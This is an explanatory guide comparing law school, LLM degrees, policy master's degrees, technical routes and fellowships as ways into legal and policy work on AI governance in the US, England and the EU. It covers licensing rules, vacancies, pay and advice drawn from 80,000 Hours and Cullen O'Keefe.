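# Law school versus other routes into legal work on AI governance

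## Which AI governance jobs need a lawyer, and how people qualify

AI governance covers the laws, rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the work is legal in a loose sense, such as drafting statutes, enforcing them, advising the companies that must follow them and working out how far a regulator's powers reach. People who want to do this work disagree about how to prepare. Some take a Juris Doctor (JD), the three-year postgraduate degree that most US lawyers hold, and a few add a research doctorate. Others take a Master of Laws (LLM), usually a one-year degree that follows a first law degree. Still others skip law school and go straight into policy or technical jobs.

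Litigators, in-house counsel and government attorneys need a licence to practise law, which in the US each state grants through bar admission. In regulatory policy, on legislative staffs and in legal research, a law degree helps, but many people work without one. About 16% of congressional staff in Washington held a JD in a 2017 survey cited in *Should you go to law school in the US*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A law degree matters little for testing AI models, running operations or advising on strategy. Real vacancies fit these three groups fairly well, though a job's title is a poor guide to its group.

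### What counts as practising law

Employers can ask for a law licence for any reason, but the law requires one only for practising law, which each US jurisdiction defines for itself. The District of Columbia's definition matters most to policy people because so many of them work there. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Rule 49. Unauthorized Practice of Law* defines practising law as providing legal services for another person "within a client relationship of trust or reliance". The court presumes that anyone who prepares a legal document for someone else, such as a deed or a lease, is practising law. Only D.C. Bar members may practise law in the District, with thirteen listed exceptions.

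A think-tank analyst might publish a paper arguing that a bill would let a federal agency inspect AI laboratories. This work normally falls outside the rule, even if the paper is dense with case law, because nobody has hired the analyst to protect their legal position. But if the analyst writes privately to an AI company to confirm that its safety plan satisfies the statute, and the company acts on that, this looks much more like legal advice to a client, which an analyst without a licence should not give.

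Research organisations that take outside requests come closer to practising law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank whose researchers also prepare legal analyses for governments, international organisations and private actors. Whether an analysis counts as legal practice depends on who relies on it and for what.

England restricts fewer kinds of legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, and lets anyone give most legal advice.

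### What employers asked for

Jobs on AI companies' legal teams are the clearest examples of AI governance work that requires a law licence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a vacancy open until May 2026 for a *Frontier Counsel* to advise its research and computing teams. The duties included helping staff who study alignment and staff who attack the models to find weaknesses. Anthropic required a JD and active membership of at least one state bar. It set the same requirement for a privacy counsel, who also needed eight years' experience, and for a *Research Counsel*, listed by PCDN, who would advise teams including interpretability and model welfare.

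The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members and committees of the US House of Representatives, hires only lawyers to do so, whereas a law degree is helpful but not required for legislative staff work. The office's *Attorney Job in Washington, DC* (2026) called for US citizenship, a degree from a law school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), and some legal work, which could include jobs held during law school. New attorneys have a year from their start date to join a bar, so a graduate can begin before being licensed. According to the office's *Career Opportunities*, its attorneys must stay impartial about the policies they draft, so someone with strong views on AI policy would have to draft the bills they dislike as carefully as the ones they favour.

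In Britain, the word "lawyer" in a job title is a less reliable sign that the job requires a legal qualification. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, advertised for a lawyer to work on its review of automated decisions by public bodies. It would accept a solicitor, a barrister or someone of comparable legal ability, such as a legal academic or legal policy expert. However, a *Senior Lawyer* advertisement on Find a job, the British government's vacancies site, required a professional legal qualification.

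The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, required no degree for its *Strategy Lead* vacancy. The job was to handle policy problems, which had recently included reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the country's anti-hacking law. It was still hard to qualify for, because the institute wanted someone who had advised ministers or senior officials and knew how to get things done across government, and three years of law school wouldn't provide either.

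The EU's AI Office fits the American categories worst. Part of the European Commission, it enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and can fine companies and order them to correct violations. In Washington, the legal side of such work would normally go to a licensed government attorney. According to the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a legal officer needs a law degree, but bar membership is not listed as a requirement. Candidates with a bachelor's degree need three years' experience, and those with a master's need two. The experience must be in EU digital, competition or product safety law and include hands-on compliance work or investigations. Candidates must also be EU citizens and know two EU languages.

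A second call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), covered about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to budget. It invited applications from technology specialists, operations specialists, legal officers and paralegals. The technology specialists will help investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act, and one profile is for people who audit AI systems against regulatory requirements. An engineer can do that job without a law degree, because the Commission considers a legal background an asset for these applicants rather than a requirement.

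LawAI's vacancy, which closed in April 2026, comes closest to testing whether legal research needs a lawyer. It offered one-year posts in US law and policy or in EU law. LawAI wanted a legal background and expected the strongest candidates to have a JD, another relevant graduate degree or a foreign equivalent, but it did not ask for a licence in either track. LawAI also offered a two-year fellowship at $130,000 a year for people aiming at a university career, listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* with a July 2026 deadline.

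The Commission gave no salary for its posts, but they are in function group IV, a grade band with a public pay scale. The lowest grade paid €4,449 a month before allowances in July 2025, and the next grade up paid €5,034, according to *Remuneration* (2025), a pay sheet from the EU agency Fusion for Energy. Staff with less than five years' experience start at the lowest grade, and those with five to seventeen years start at the next, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025).

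| Post | Degree | Licence | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Counsel | JD | Active US state bar membership | $265,000–$320,000 a year |
| House Office of the Legislative Counsel, attorney | Degree from an ABA-accredited law school | Bar membership within a year of starting | $100,274 a year |
| Law Commission, lawyer | Any subject, usually upper second class or better | Solicitor or barrister, or comparable legal ability | £58,511–£70,725 a year, depending on location |
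| LawAI, research scholar (US or EU law) | Typically a JD, another relevant graduate degree or a foreign equivalent | None | $100,000–$140,000 a year; senior scholars $125,000–$175,000 |
| European Commission, AI Office legal officer | Law degree plus two or three years' experience | None | From about €4,449 a month |
| European Commission, AI Office technology specialist | No law degree | None | From about €4,449 a month |
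| AI Security Institute, Strategy Lead | None listed | None | £54,415–£64,995 a year |

Pay depends far more on the employer than on the licence. Anthropic's lawyer earns roughly three times as much as the House's, though both jobs require bar admission. An unlicensed LawAI researcher earns about as much as the House attorney at the bottom of the pay range and considerably more near the top. A handful of vacancies can't establish what is typical, but these show that a licence alone doesn't determine pay.

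### Qualifying in the United States

The standard American route to a law licence is a bachelor's degree, normally four years and in any subject, followed by a three-year JD. The graduate must then pass a state's bar examination and a check of moral character before the state grants the licence. The law school's accreditation matters because most states admit new graduates of ABA-approved schools without further conditions, but require graduates of other schools to practise elsewhere first or apply for a waiver. According to the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), Florida moved to its own definition of an accredited school on October 1, 2026. Texas keeps a court-approved list, which for now includes every ABA-approved school.

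A few states let people study under a practising lawyer or judge instead of going to law school. The Colleges of Law's *How to become a lawyer in California* (2021) names four that do not require a law degree: California, Vermont, Virginia and Washington. In New York and Maine, study in a law office can replace only part of law school. According to NCBE, New York allows it after one completed year at an ABA-approved school. Maine requires two-thirds of a law degree, followed by at least a year in a law office.

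In California, for example, apprentices need two years of college or equivalent examination results to enter, according to the State Bar of California's *Applying to the Law Office Study Program*. They then study for four years, at least 72 hours a month. The supervising lawyer or judge must oversee them directly for 20 of those hours and set a written examination every month. An ordinary job in a law office earns no credit under the rules in the State Bar's *Study in a Law Office or Judge's Chamber*. Apprentices must pass a state examination after the first year to continue. They can take the bar exam only after all four years, and the State Bar warns that they generally pass it less often than law school graduates.

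An apprentice who passes holds a full California licence and can take cases to court, but that licence would not have met the requirements for the vacancies above. The House drafting office hires only graduates of accredited law schools, and Anthropic wanted a JD as well as bar membership. For AI governance work, the apprenticeship therefore suits people who plan to litigate or set up a practice, but hardly anyone who hopes to be hired by the better-known institutions.

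### Qualifying in England and Wales

England and Wales have two main kinds of lawyer. Barristers, who specialise in court advocacy, have their own regulator and training. Solicitors, the larger profession, now qualify through the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE), which began in 2021. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Questions and answers*, candidates need a degree in any subject or an equivalent, a pass in both parts of the SQE, two years of qualifying work experience and a clean character check. They must pass SQE1, which tests legal knowledge, before taking SQE2, which tests practical skills.

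Of these systems, this one is the most open to people who did not study law. A computer science graduate needs no second degree. Many take a conversion course to learn the material, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority no longer prescribes any course, according to its *SQE training options*. School leavers can also take a paid solicitor apprenticeship, which includes the same examinations and leads to a qualification that counts as a degree.

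The two years of work can be spread over up to four organisations, and a solicitor or a firm's compliance officer must confirm each period. The work must involve providing legal services. A placement with an AI company's lawyers should qualify. Research on bills at a think tank may well not, because the researcher has no client and provides no legal service, which is also largely why the researcher needs no licence.

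From October 2026, candidates booking the exams pay £2,006 for SQE1 and £3,086 for SQE2, or £5,092 in total, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Reports find SQE to be robust with improvements made*. The pass rates at the two SQE1 sittings in 2025 were 56% and 41%. The SQE2 pass rate was higher, at 81% in the 2024/25 academic year, but SQE1 had already removed many of the weaker candidates. Candidates get three attempts at each part within six years, according to *Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE)*, a British careers guide from Prospects.

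### Qualifying in the European Union

There is no EU law licence, and each member state trains and admits its own lawyers. The AI Office hires from all 27 countries, which may be one reason it asks for a degree and experience but not bar membership.

Germany has one of the longer routes. Its Judiciary Act sets the same training for future judges and for lawyers in private practice. Students study law at university, for which the act allows five years, and finish with the first examination. They then complete the *Referendariat*, two years of paid practical training in courts, public authorities and law firms. Anyone who passes the second state examination at the end can apply to a regional bar for admission as a *Rechtsanwalt*, or attorney. The usual English route for graduates in other subjects, a short conversion course, does not qualify someone in Germany.

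### From school to licence

A student who leaves school at eighteen and gets a licence as early as possible needs a little over seven years in the United States, with four for a bachelor's degree, three for a JD, and then the bar exam and the wait for its result. California's apprenticeship could cut the total to about six years, with two of college and four of study. In England, it takes a few months over five years. The student takes a three-year law degree, fits SQE1 in around it, works for two years, sits SQE2 and then waits 14 to 18 weeks for the results, by Prospects' estimate. A student who takes a degree in another subject needs about six years, including a one-year conversion course. Germany takes about seven years, plus any wait for a training place.

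These are close to minimum times. Many Americans work for a few years before law school, and failing SQE1 delays an English candidate by months. The US route still takes longer than the English one, almost entirely because Americans must study law as a second degree.

### What an LLM adds

An LLM degree does not by itself license anyone to practise law. For bar admission, it mainly helps lawyers who trained abroad and want to practise in the US, usually in New York. NCBE's *Comprehensive Guide to Bar Admission Requirements 2019* (2019) included New York among the states that let graduates of foreign law schools sit the exam, and an LLM from an approved American school can make up for some shortfalls in the foreign degree. That guide is seven years old, so an applicant should check the details with the state's examiners before paying for a course. Elsewhere the degree may only support a request.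 Maryland can grant a waiver based on a qualifying LLM, and Indiana's examiners have discretion to admit a foreign-trained lawyer who has added a graduate degree in American law.

An LLM adds much less for someone with a JD from an accredited school. According to Georgetown Law's *Degrees and Certifications*, its technology LLM is for recent law graduates who want to enter the field and for mid-career lawyers and policymakers. A JD holder gets specialised courses and contacts from it but no new route to practising law, and none of the American employers above asked for an LLM. The AI Office is a partial exception. Its legal officers need one year less of experience if they have a master's degree in law, and as the call is worded, an LLM on top of a degree in another subject could meet the academic requirement.

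People without a first degree in law can take an LLM at British law schools, and one graduate in computer science with artificial intelligence has published an account of doing so. The graduate took an LLM in space law at Northumbria Law School, finishing in 2021. Roughly 70% of the cohort were lawyers, and about 20% were computer scientists and engineers. The course included modules on AI law and trained the scientists in legal research. The graduate found it harder to adjust from scientific to legal writing and research than to learn the law itself, and went on to a PhD in law at the same school on the use of AI in policing and as evidence in court.

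The graduate was optimistic about demand for people with this mix but clear about still not being a lawyer. The account suggests that a conversion course would be the next step toward giving legal advice. Under the solicitors' regulator's current rules, that course is optional because the original computer science degree already meets the academic requirement. The graduate would still need to pass the SQE and complete two years of qualifying work, and neither the LLM nor the PhD exempts anyone from these requirements.

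## The case for a law degree

Two sources set out most of the case for law school as a way into AI governance, and both are several years old. One is a guide that 80,000 Hours adapted from an earlier guide by other writers. It draws on public information and the experience of people who had recently attended or considered law school, and 80,000 Hours presents it as "best guesses". Most of its figures date from 2021 and 2022, though 80,000 Hours has updated parts of the text since. Its overall verdict is "sometimes recommended", mainly for people who already have a clear plan for using the degree.

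The other source is Cullen O'Keefe, who finished a JD at Harvard in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. Five months into the job, he took questions from effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (2020). He stayed at OpenAI for four and a half years, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*, and is now managing director of research at LawAI. His 2026 publications are about AI and the rule of law rather than careers, and he doesn't seem to have revised his advice in public.

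### What legal training adds

Law school teaches people what the answer to a legal question must contain, where to find each part and which parts remain uncertain. For policy work, 80,000 Hours puts more weight on learning to see how a proposal could fail. A court might block it or read it differently from the people who wrote it, or an agency might lack the power to adopt it.

O'Keefe used this training at OpenAI to work through the laws that govern an AI developer's dealings with governments, consumers and rival developers. He looked for unusual cases that existing law didn't clearly cover. He listed eleven law-school subjects that had helped him, including administrative law, national security law, patents and antitrust.

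Administrative law governs what agencies may do. Suppose someone proposes that the US Commerce Department should require every developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models, to pass a safety test before release. The department already has a centre that tests such models, but an administrative lawyer would first ask where the department gets the power to make testing mandatory. As *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) puts it, "Authority must flow from Congress". The president can direct the department, but an executive order can't give it powers over private companies that neither a statute nor the Constitution provides.

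The lawyer would then look for a statute. The best-known candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report how they trained and secured powerful models, and the results of their safety tests. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo, traces that order mainly to section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

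The section's wording seems to cover almost anything, but a court would probably also consider its purpose and how presidents have used it. They have mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, so Biden's open-ended reporting requirement was unusual. The memo still describes some public objections to the order as legally dubious, including the claim that the act covers only production. But it says a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The act was due to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on the memo now would have to check what Congress did next.

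In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read the same part of the act more narrowly. They wrote in May 2026, after President Trump had rescinded Biden's order and while his administration was considering its own review system. They saw the information power as a way to inspect companies' records and find weak points in supply chains, and concluded that forcing a company to disclose a model didn't fit neatly under any part of the act. They also quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions, though LawAI had listed it among the more promising options for AI oversight in general.

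How much this matters depends on what the proposal demands. Asking a company for the results of tests it has already run only requests information. Making it hand over a model for the government to test goes further. Forbidding release until the model passes amounts to licensing, and section 705 offers no obvious basis for that. The proposal should therefore either go to Congress or become voluntary. Ball and Frazier recommended a voluntary version, in which companies would give the Commerce Department's centre a model two or three weeks before general release. If the tests revealed an imminent and serious cyber risk, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing fund to help likely victims prepare.

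Trump's order of June 2026 also made review voluntary, creating a 30-day process with no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the result as a de facto licensing system, although the government had not published the framework. In November, PBS News wrote in *AP sources* (2026) that staff at the Commerce Department's centre were reporting informally to the White House. A lawyer would now want to know whether a company can refuse a review in practice, and which office is responsible if the company objects.

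A proposal that stalls in Washington could also go to a state legislature, which, unlike a federal agency, doesn't need Congress to grant it power. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). For a lawyer, the question is whether federal law overrides the state law.

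An engineer could design an excellent safety test without noticing that nobody can make companies take it. Anyone could learn this much from a few articles, and 80,000 Hours accepts that people can learn enough law for research without going to law school, but it says law school can make them much more effective researchers. LawAI's disagreement with Ball and Frazier suggests why this might be true. It is easy to find the text of section 705 but much harder to judge how broadly a court would let a president interpret it.

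### Jobs the degree opens

A JD also opens up jobs that require a law licence, and 80,000 Hours lists some that are close to policymaking. Treasury lawyers advise on sanctions, and State Department lawyers help design arms-control agreements and check that countries comply with them. The federal government employed nearly 42,000 practising lawyers in September 2021.

Some employers prefer a JD for competitive policy jobs that don't require one, and 80,000 Hours suggests that the degree may help people get promoted to influential posts later. The evidence for this is thin and consists largely of examples of prominent people with law degrees, including most US senators and more than a third of representatives. Many were ambitious before they went to law school and might have risen anyway. In the 2017 survey of congressional staff, about 30% had a master's degree, nearly twice the share with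 a JD.

O'Keefe argued more broadly that a JD is "an asset for pretty much any career in government", including work on pandemics, weapons of mass destruction, space law and animal welfare. Someone who goes to law school for AI policy but dislikes the field, or can't get into it, therefore has many other options. A more specialised qualification would probably offer fewer.

Vanderbilt Law's *Navigating Different Paths to Legal Careers in AI and Technology Policy* describes a 2025 careers panel whose speakers had taken several of these paths. Sean Perryman began as a litigator, then became counsel to the House oversight committee, where he led the first congressional investigation into facial recognition. He now heads AI and fairness policy at Uber. Dawn Maruna worked in IT management before law school and later became a privacy lawyer at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company whose privacy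 team leads its AI governance. But Asad Ramzanali got jobs on Capitol Hill and in the White House science office with a master's in public policy.

Maruna's career fits another argument from 80,000 Hours, that law school lets people restart their careers. Legal employers care little about what most applicants did beforehand, so a weak or unrelated work history hurts them less. 80,000 Hours adds that many people are too quick to use law school this way when they have better options.

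### O'Keefe's rule on school rank

O'Keefe's advice depends on which school admits the applicant. American lawyers group the top schools into tiers by reputation. The T3 are Harvard, Yale and Stanford, the T6 adds Columbia, Chicago and New York University, and the T14 are the fourteen schools traditionally ranked highest. O'Keefe said that people admitted to a T3 school should start with a fairly strong presumption in favour of going, and that those admitted to another T6 school should probably go. He said they should seriously consider the rest of the T14, but employment figures at the bottom of the T14 are very different from those at the top. He told them to be wary of any school outside the T14.

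His reasons were mostly about hiring. He said students at T3 schools could easily get jobs at the big commercial firms, while those near the bottom of the T14 often struggled. This puzzled him, because firms could have hired those students and paid them less. His best guess was that firms recruit from the T6 to signal their quality and win clients. Good schools also had higher bar-exam pass rates, though he noted that other factors might explain this. He thought the average law school offered a good financial return, but with a risk of large debts and a poor job.

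80,000 Hours gives a reason that applies more directly to public-interest work: employers use an applicant's law school as a crude filter because the most influential legal jobs in government and advocacy have far more applicants than posts. Schools outside the T14 may charge about as much as top schools while leading to quite different careers.

The rule is weaker for people who don't plan to practise. O'Keefe questioned how much the firms' preferences mattered to anyone who wasn't going into law for the money. 80,000 Hours says that rank matters less when the person hiring isn't a lawyer, as in some congressional offices and think tanks. Location may matter too. Georgetown, which is in Washington and traditionally ranks near the bottom of the T14, had 14 alumni in Congress in 2019, second only to Harvard's 23. Yale had more than Georgetown relative to its size.

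A forum user called Linch raised a problem with the rule. If all that people know about themselves is that they got into a T14 school but not a T3 school, this suggests that they have weaker prospects both in law and outside it, so they still have to compare the two.

O'Keefe replied that it might be more complicated. Test scores and college grades predict law-school performance fairly well, he said, but researchers disagree about how much law-school grades matter for later success. He also noted that law firms are very attached to the top schools. If prestige counts for more in law than elsewhere, missing the T3 hurts a legal career more than it hurts other careers, and the rule still holds. This is plausible for big firms, but O'Keefe offered no evidence that it holds for AI policy jobs. Linch's point also matters less to people who know more about their other options. For a computer scientist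 with a good publication record, a law-school rejection is weak evidence about the prospects of a technical career.

### Getting relevant work during the degree

A JD normally leaves time for at least two full-time summer internships, and students often split the second summer between two employers, for six to eight weeks each. They can also do part-time placements during term. 80,000 Hours sees this as a low-commitment way to try out different workplaces, including government offices where permanent staff tend to stay in similar roles for years.

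One of these summers was decisive for O'Keefe's own career. In 2018, after his second year, he interned at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and found that the work suited him. This was a gamble, because most students spend that summer at the firm that later hires them. O'Keefe had also now spent both summers in public-interest work, which firms would have seen as a sign that he was likely to leave early.

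He warned that general credentials are "probably insufficient" for the AI policy jobs he thought most valuable. Applicants also need work that shows they can handle the field's unusual problems. Such work is hard to get because the people who want to enter the field far outnumber those who can supervise them. He said he had been lucky, partly because he was in law school just as the Oxford centre was setting up its internships. He also passed on a note from Jack Clark, then manager of OpenAI's policy team. Clark wrote that the team was as happy to hire someone with no degree and verifiable industry experience as someone with a PhD, but that it insisted on technical familiarity.

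If O'Keefe is right, much of the value of law school comes from what students do outside ordinary classes. Some contributors to the 80,000 Hours guide said the same of their own time there. But some of these opportunities don't require enrolling in law school. LawAI's paid summer fellowship in US law and policy, for example, takes professionals and academics as well as law students. Past fellows have gone on to the Commerce Department, AI companies and think tanks. Applications are open until January 29, 2027.

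### Clinics

Law-school clinics are courses for credit in which students do supervised legal or policy work for real clients. Some give students direct experience of AI policy. The Washington State attorney general's office, which administers the state's AI task force, asked the Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic at the University of Washington for background research. Eight students divided the work. One summarised civil rights laws and how they work in practice, and another built a spreadsheet of state AI bills, recording which had passed, been vetoed or died in committee. Others studied foreign regulation and the harm that faulty facial recognition causes, according to UW Law. The attorney general's office thanked the clinic in the task force's first report, published in December 2024.

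The University of Michigan's AI Law and Policy Clinic mainly builds software, though its name sounds closer to AI governance. Students earn five credits for developing and evaluating AI tools with courts, legal aid providers and community groups, according to Michigan Law. Examples in *New Michigan Law Clinic to Explore if AI Tools Can Broaden Legal* (Morioka, 2025) include tools that save time for overworked lawyers and tools that help people represent themselves in court. This work could teach a student a good deal about how AI systems fail in use, but it would be much less help to someone who wanted a writing sample on agency powers.

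UCLA's Information Policy Lab, a practicum-style course, does work more like Washington's. Its students researched whether the law protects people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or appearance, and whether those protections work in practice. Their partners included the Consumer Federation of America and the National Association of Voice Actors, according to UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*.

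A clinic's name is a poor guide to its work, so applicants should ask who its recent clients were and what the students produced for them. A survey of state laws for an attorney general is policy work, while a chatbot for a legal aid office is tool-building. People who want to draft bills or file comments with a regulator should ask to see recent examples, because a clinic can do policy research without doing either. They should also ask how often AI policy projects come up. Washington's came from one office's request, so the next year's students might get something different.

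### Adding a PhD

A JD/PhD mainly suits people who want to be law professors, especially if their research needs training that law school doesn't provide, such as statistics or computer science. Peter Henderson, who works on AI and law at Princeton, has a JD and a PhD in computer science, both from Stanford. LawAI has encouraged applicants for a research fellowship to bring methods from economics, history or empirical legal studies.

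An American PhD usually takes five years or more, on top of three for the JD. Joint programmes let students count some work towards both degrees, but the two together are still likely to take around seven years. Top PhD programmes commonly fund their students in full, as 80,000 Hours notes, while law students usually rely on loans and scholarships, so applicants have reason to check whether a joint programme's funding covers the law-school years.

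People with a JD may not need a further doctorate to get time for research. LawAI designed its academic fellowship as an alternative to the temporary university posts that aspiring law professors often take. Fellows spend their time writing the scholarship they will need to apply for permanent jobs.

80,000 Hours calls a research doctorate an unusual step for people who want to practise law or make policy, and warns that adding a second elite credential brings diminishing returns. The time a doctorate takes is a particular problem in AI policy. A student who began a seven-year JD/PhD in 2023 will finish in 2030. Biden issued his reporting order in that student's first year, and by the fourth year Trump had rescinded it and set up a voluntary review of his own. A future professor can study these changes from a university, but someone who wanted to help write the rules would have spent those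 years as a student.

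## The case for entering without a law degree

Most AI policy jobs don't require a JD, and people can prepare for them in less time than law school takes or with someone else paying. Employers can also judge applicants by their writing, so someone who has already written a good paper on chip export controls may gain little from spending three years on a degree to signal the same ability.

80,000 Hours says law school is likely to be a poor choice for several kinds of people. Some have no clear plan for the degree or can't see how it would help them. Others already have elite credentials, or would have to leave important work that suits them well. Both reasons apply to a machine learning engineer with a degree from a famous university and an offer from a think tank. People with family commitments may struggle to find 50 or more hours a week for coursework. Some people would also find the stress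 unusually hard on them, as professors often question students without warning in front of several dozen classmates.

80,000 Hours also thinks many people enter law school partly to avoid deciding on a career. Law school is expensive, and they still have to decide afterwards.

### Policy master's degrees

According to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, a master's in a subject like public policy, international affairs or security studies often offers the best balance of benefits and drawbacks for people who want to work in US policy. Most full-time courses take two years, with an internship in the summer between them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top schools accept 15% to 50% of applicants. Work experience can make up for weaker grades. Princeton and Yale charge no tuition for their main policy master's, but those courses are small and highly competitive.

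Many master's programmes in Washington hold classes in the evening, so students can work in policy during the degree, sometimes full time, and start building a record before they graduate. A master's also qualifies applicants for GS-9, the same federal grade as a JD and four grades above the one for a bachelor's degree. The third year of law school doesn't raise the starting grade for a federal job that doesn't need a lawyer.

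Think tanks vary more in the credentials they expect. 80,000 Hours quotes a 2017 count by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who found that 53% of scholars held PhDs at a group of think tanks founded before 1960, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980. At some of the more traditional think tanks, a JD or PhD may count for more than a master's.

The federal route has narrowed since 80,000 Hours compiled this advice, which uses tuition figures for 2023–24. 80,000 Hours mentions the Presidential Management Fellowship, which for decades brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies, among the opportunities a master's could lead to. President Trump ended the programme by executive order in early 2025. That March, Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) reported that agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them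 on leave. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since issued the final rules closing the programme. A master's can still lead to Congress or a think tank.

### Technical degrees and technical work

Around the end of 2021, 80,000 Hours ranked machine learning first among graduate subjects for AI policy, for people who could get into a top-ten computer science school. For others, it suggested law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, or strategic studies for people who wanted to put policy into practice. This ranking is now mainly of historical interest. In its guide to policy master's degrees, 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a science or engineering PhD as a way into policy, because it takes so long and doesn't teach students how government works.

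A funded PhD still makes sense for people who want an academic career or a senior job in science policy or research funding that requires a doctorate. It also suits people who can spend the PhD on a question that policymakers need answered, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A computer scientist who would enjoy the research has a much better reason to do a PhD than someone who only wants the title.

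People can also get technical knowledge at work. In the hiring note that O'Keefe passed on, Jack Clark said OpenAI's policy team insisted on technical familiarity because its staff worked alongside technical teams on projects such as the language model GPT-2, but it did not require a degree. Clark also wanted each person to have an "idiosyncratic specialism", such as the geopolitics of computing power or attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

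Law could be such a specialism, and O'Keefe had joined the team straight from law school. Clark's account therefore shows that the team didn't need everyone to have a law degree, though it may still have valued one. The account is also nearly seven years old and describes one team at a company that has since grown enormously. Some recent vacancies still don't require a law degree, including the AI Security Institute's strategy post, which listed no degree requirement at all.

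O'Keefe advised that trying the research was probably worth more than adding another qualification, because the skills that mattered were hard to describe and best measured by doing the work. A trial project also shows people whether they enjoy this kind of research. He suggested that people who couldn't find a supervisor do research on more general AI policy.

### Working in Congress or at a think tank

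According to 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, people can start in a junior job in Congress straight after college and work their way up, or build expertise elsewhere and enter at a more senior level. Think tanks also hire some people with bachelor's degrees as junior staff, but senior posts usually require at least a master's and often a PhD. A junior job in either place can be a two- or three-year trial before law school, or the start of a career without it.

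A 2017 survey of congressional staff in Washington suggests that working there without a law degree is common. About 16% held a JD and 30% a master's, so even if nobody held both, more than half had neither. The figures probably come from the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, which went to 8,485 people and got 441 replies. The group gives a margin of error of 4.5%, but this doesn't account for the possibility that the 5% who replied differed from everyone else. Staff with graduate degrees may well have been more willing to answer questions from political scientists.

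The U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* is based on replies from just over half of the House's 10,356 employees. A bachelor's was the highest degree for 53% of respondents and a master's for 20%. These figures support the same conclusion as the other set from 2019, though the share with a master's is lower, possibly because the survey included staff in members' home districts.

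The R Street Institute's *Working On The Hill* distinguishes committees, which work through bills in detail, from the personal offices of individual members. Nearly 29% of committee staff had a master's degree, compared with less than 18% of staff in personal offices. Committees also employed many lawyers, while personal offices employed far fewer. Someone without a law degree will therefore probably find it easier to start in a member's office, and will face more competition from lawyers if they later try to move to a committee.

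### Fellowships

Fellowships pay people to spend a few months or a year in a policy job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, runs one of the best-known AI fellowships. It places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and pays their salaries while the host directs their work. According to its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, Horizon values ability, attitude and knowledge above formal credentials and doesn't require policy experience. Applicants can show expertise through a job, research, policy writing or serious private study.

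TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress, where their duties include writing legislation. Its early-career fellowship is open to US citizens and to people eligible for DACA, the programme for immigrants brought to the country as children. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* rules out people with only a new bachelor's degree and no work experience beyond internships. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where O'Keefe interned, has no strict degree requirements for its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

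| Fellowship | Length | Who can apply | Pay | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | 6 months | Typically under three years' full-time work and no PhD | $78,000 base salary | Think tanks |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, with a possible second term | Typically three or more years' relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 base salary | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| TechCongress, early career | 10 months | Two to six years' experience, or a recent technical graduate degree | $6,500 a month | Congress |
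| GovAI, winter fellow | 3 months | No strict degree requirements | $21,000 in total | Washington, in person |

The table's terms for congressional fellows come from TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. For people who can't leave their jobs, another option is Horizon's online Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May. It has no minimum education or work experience requirements, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

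The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate* job notice from early this year. Nearly all its fellows find a host, and over 90% of those who finish go on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

But Horizon chooses its fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a paid work test. Many of the people who pass would probably have found policy jobs anyway, and the 90% figure does not measure an applicant's chance of getting in. Such programmes can be extremely selective. The University of Chicago's new policy fellowship for science graduates took 15 people from nearly 800 applicants, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Fifteen elite students selected inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026). When Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders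 Pledge evaluated it for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

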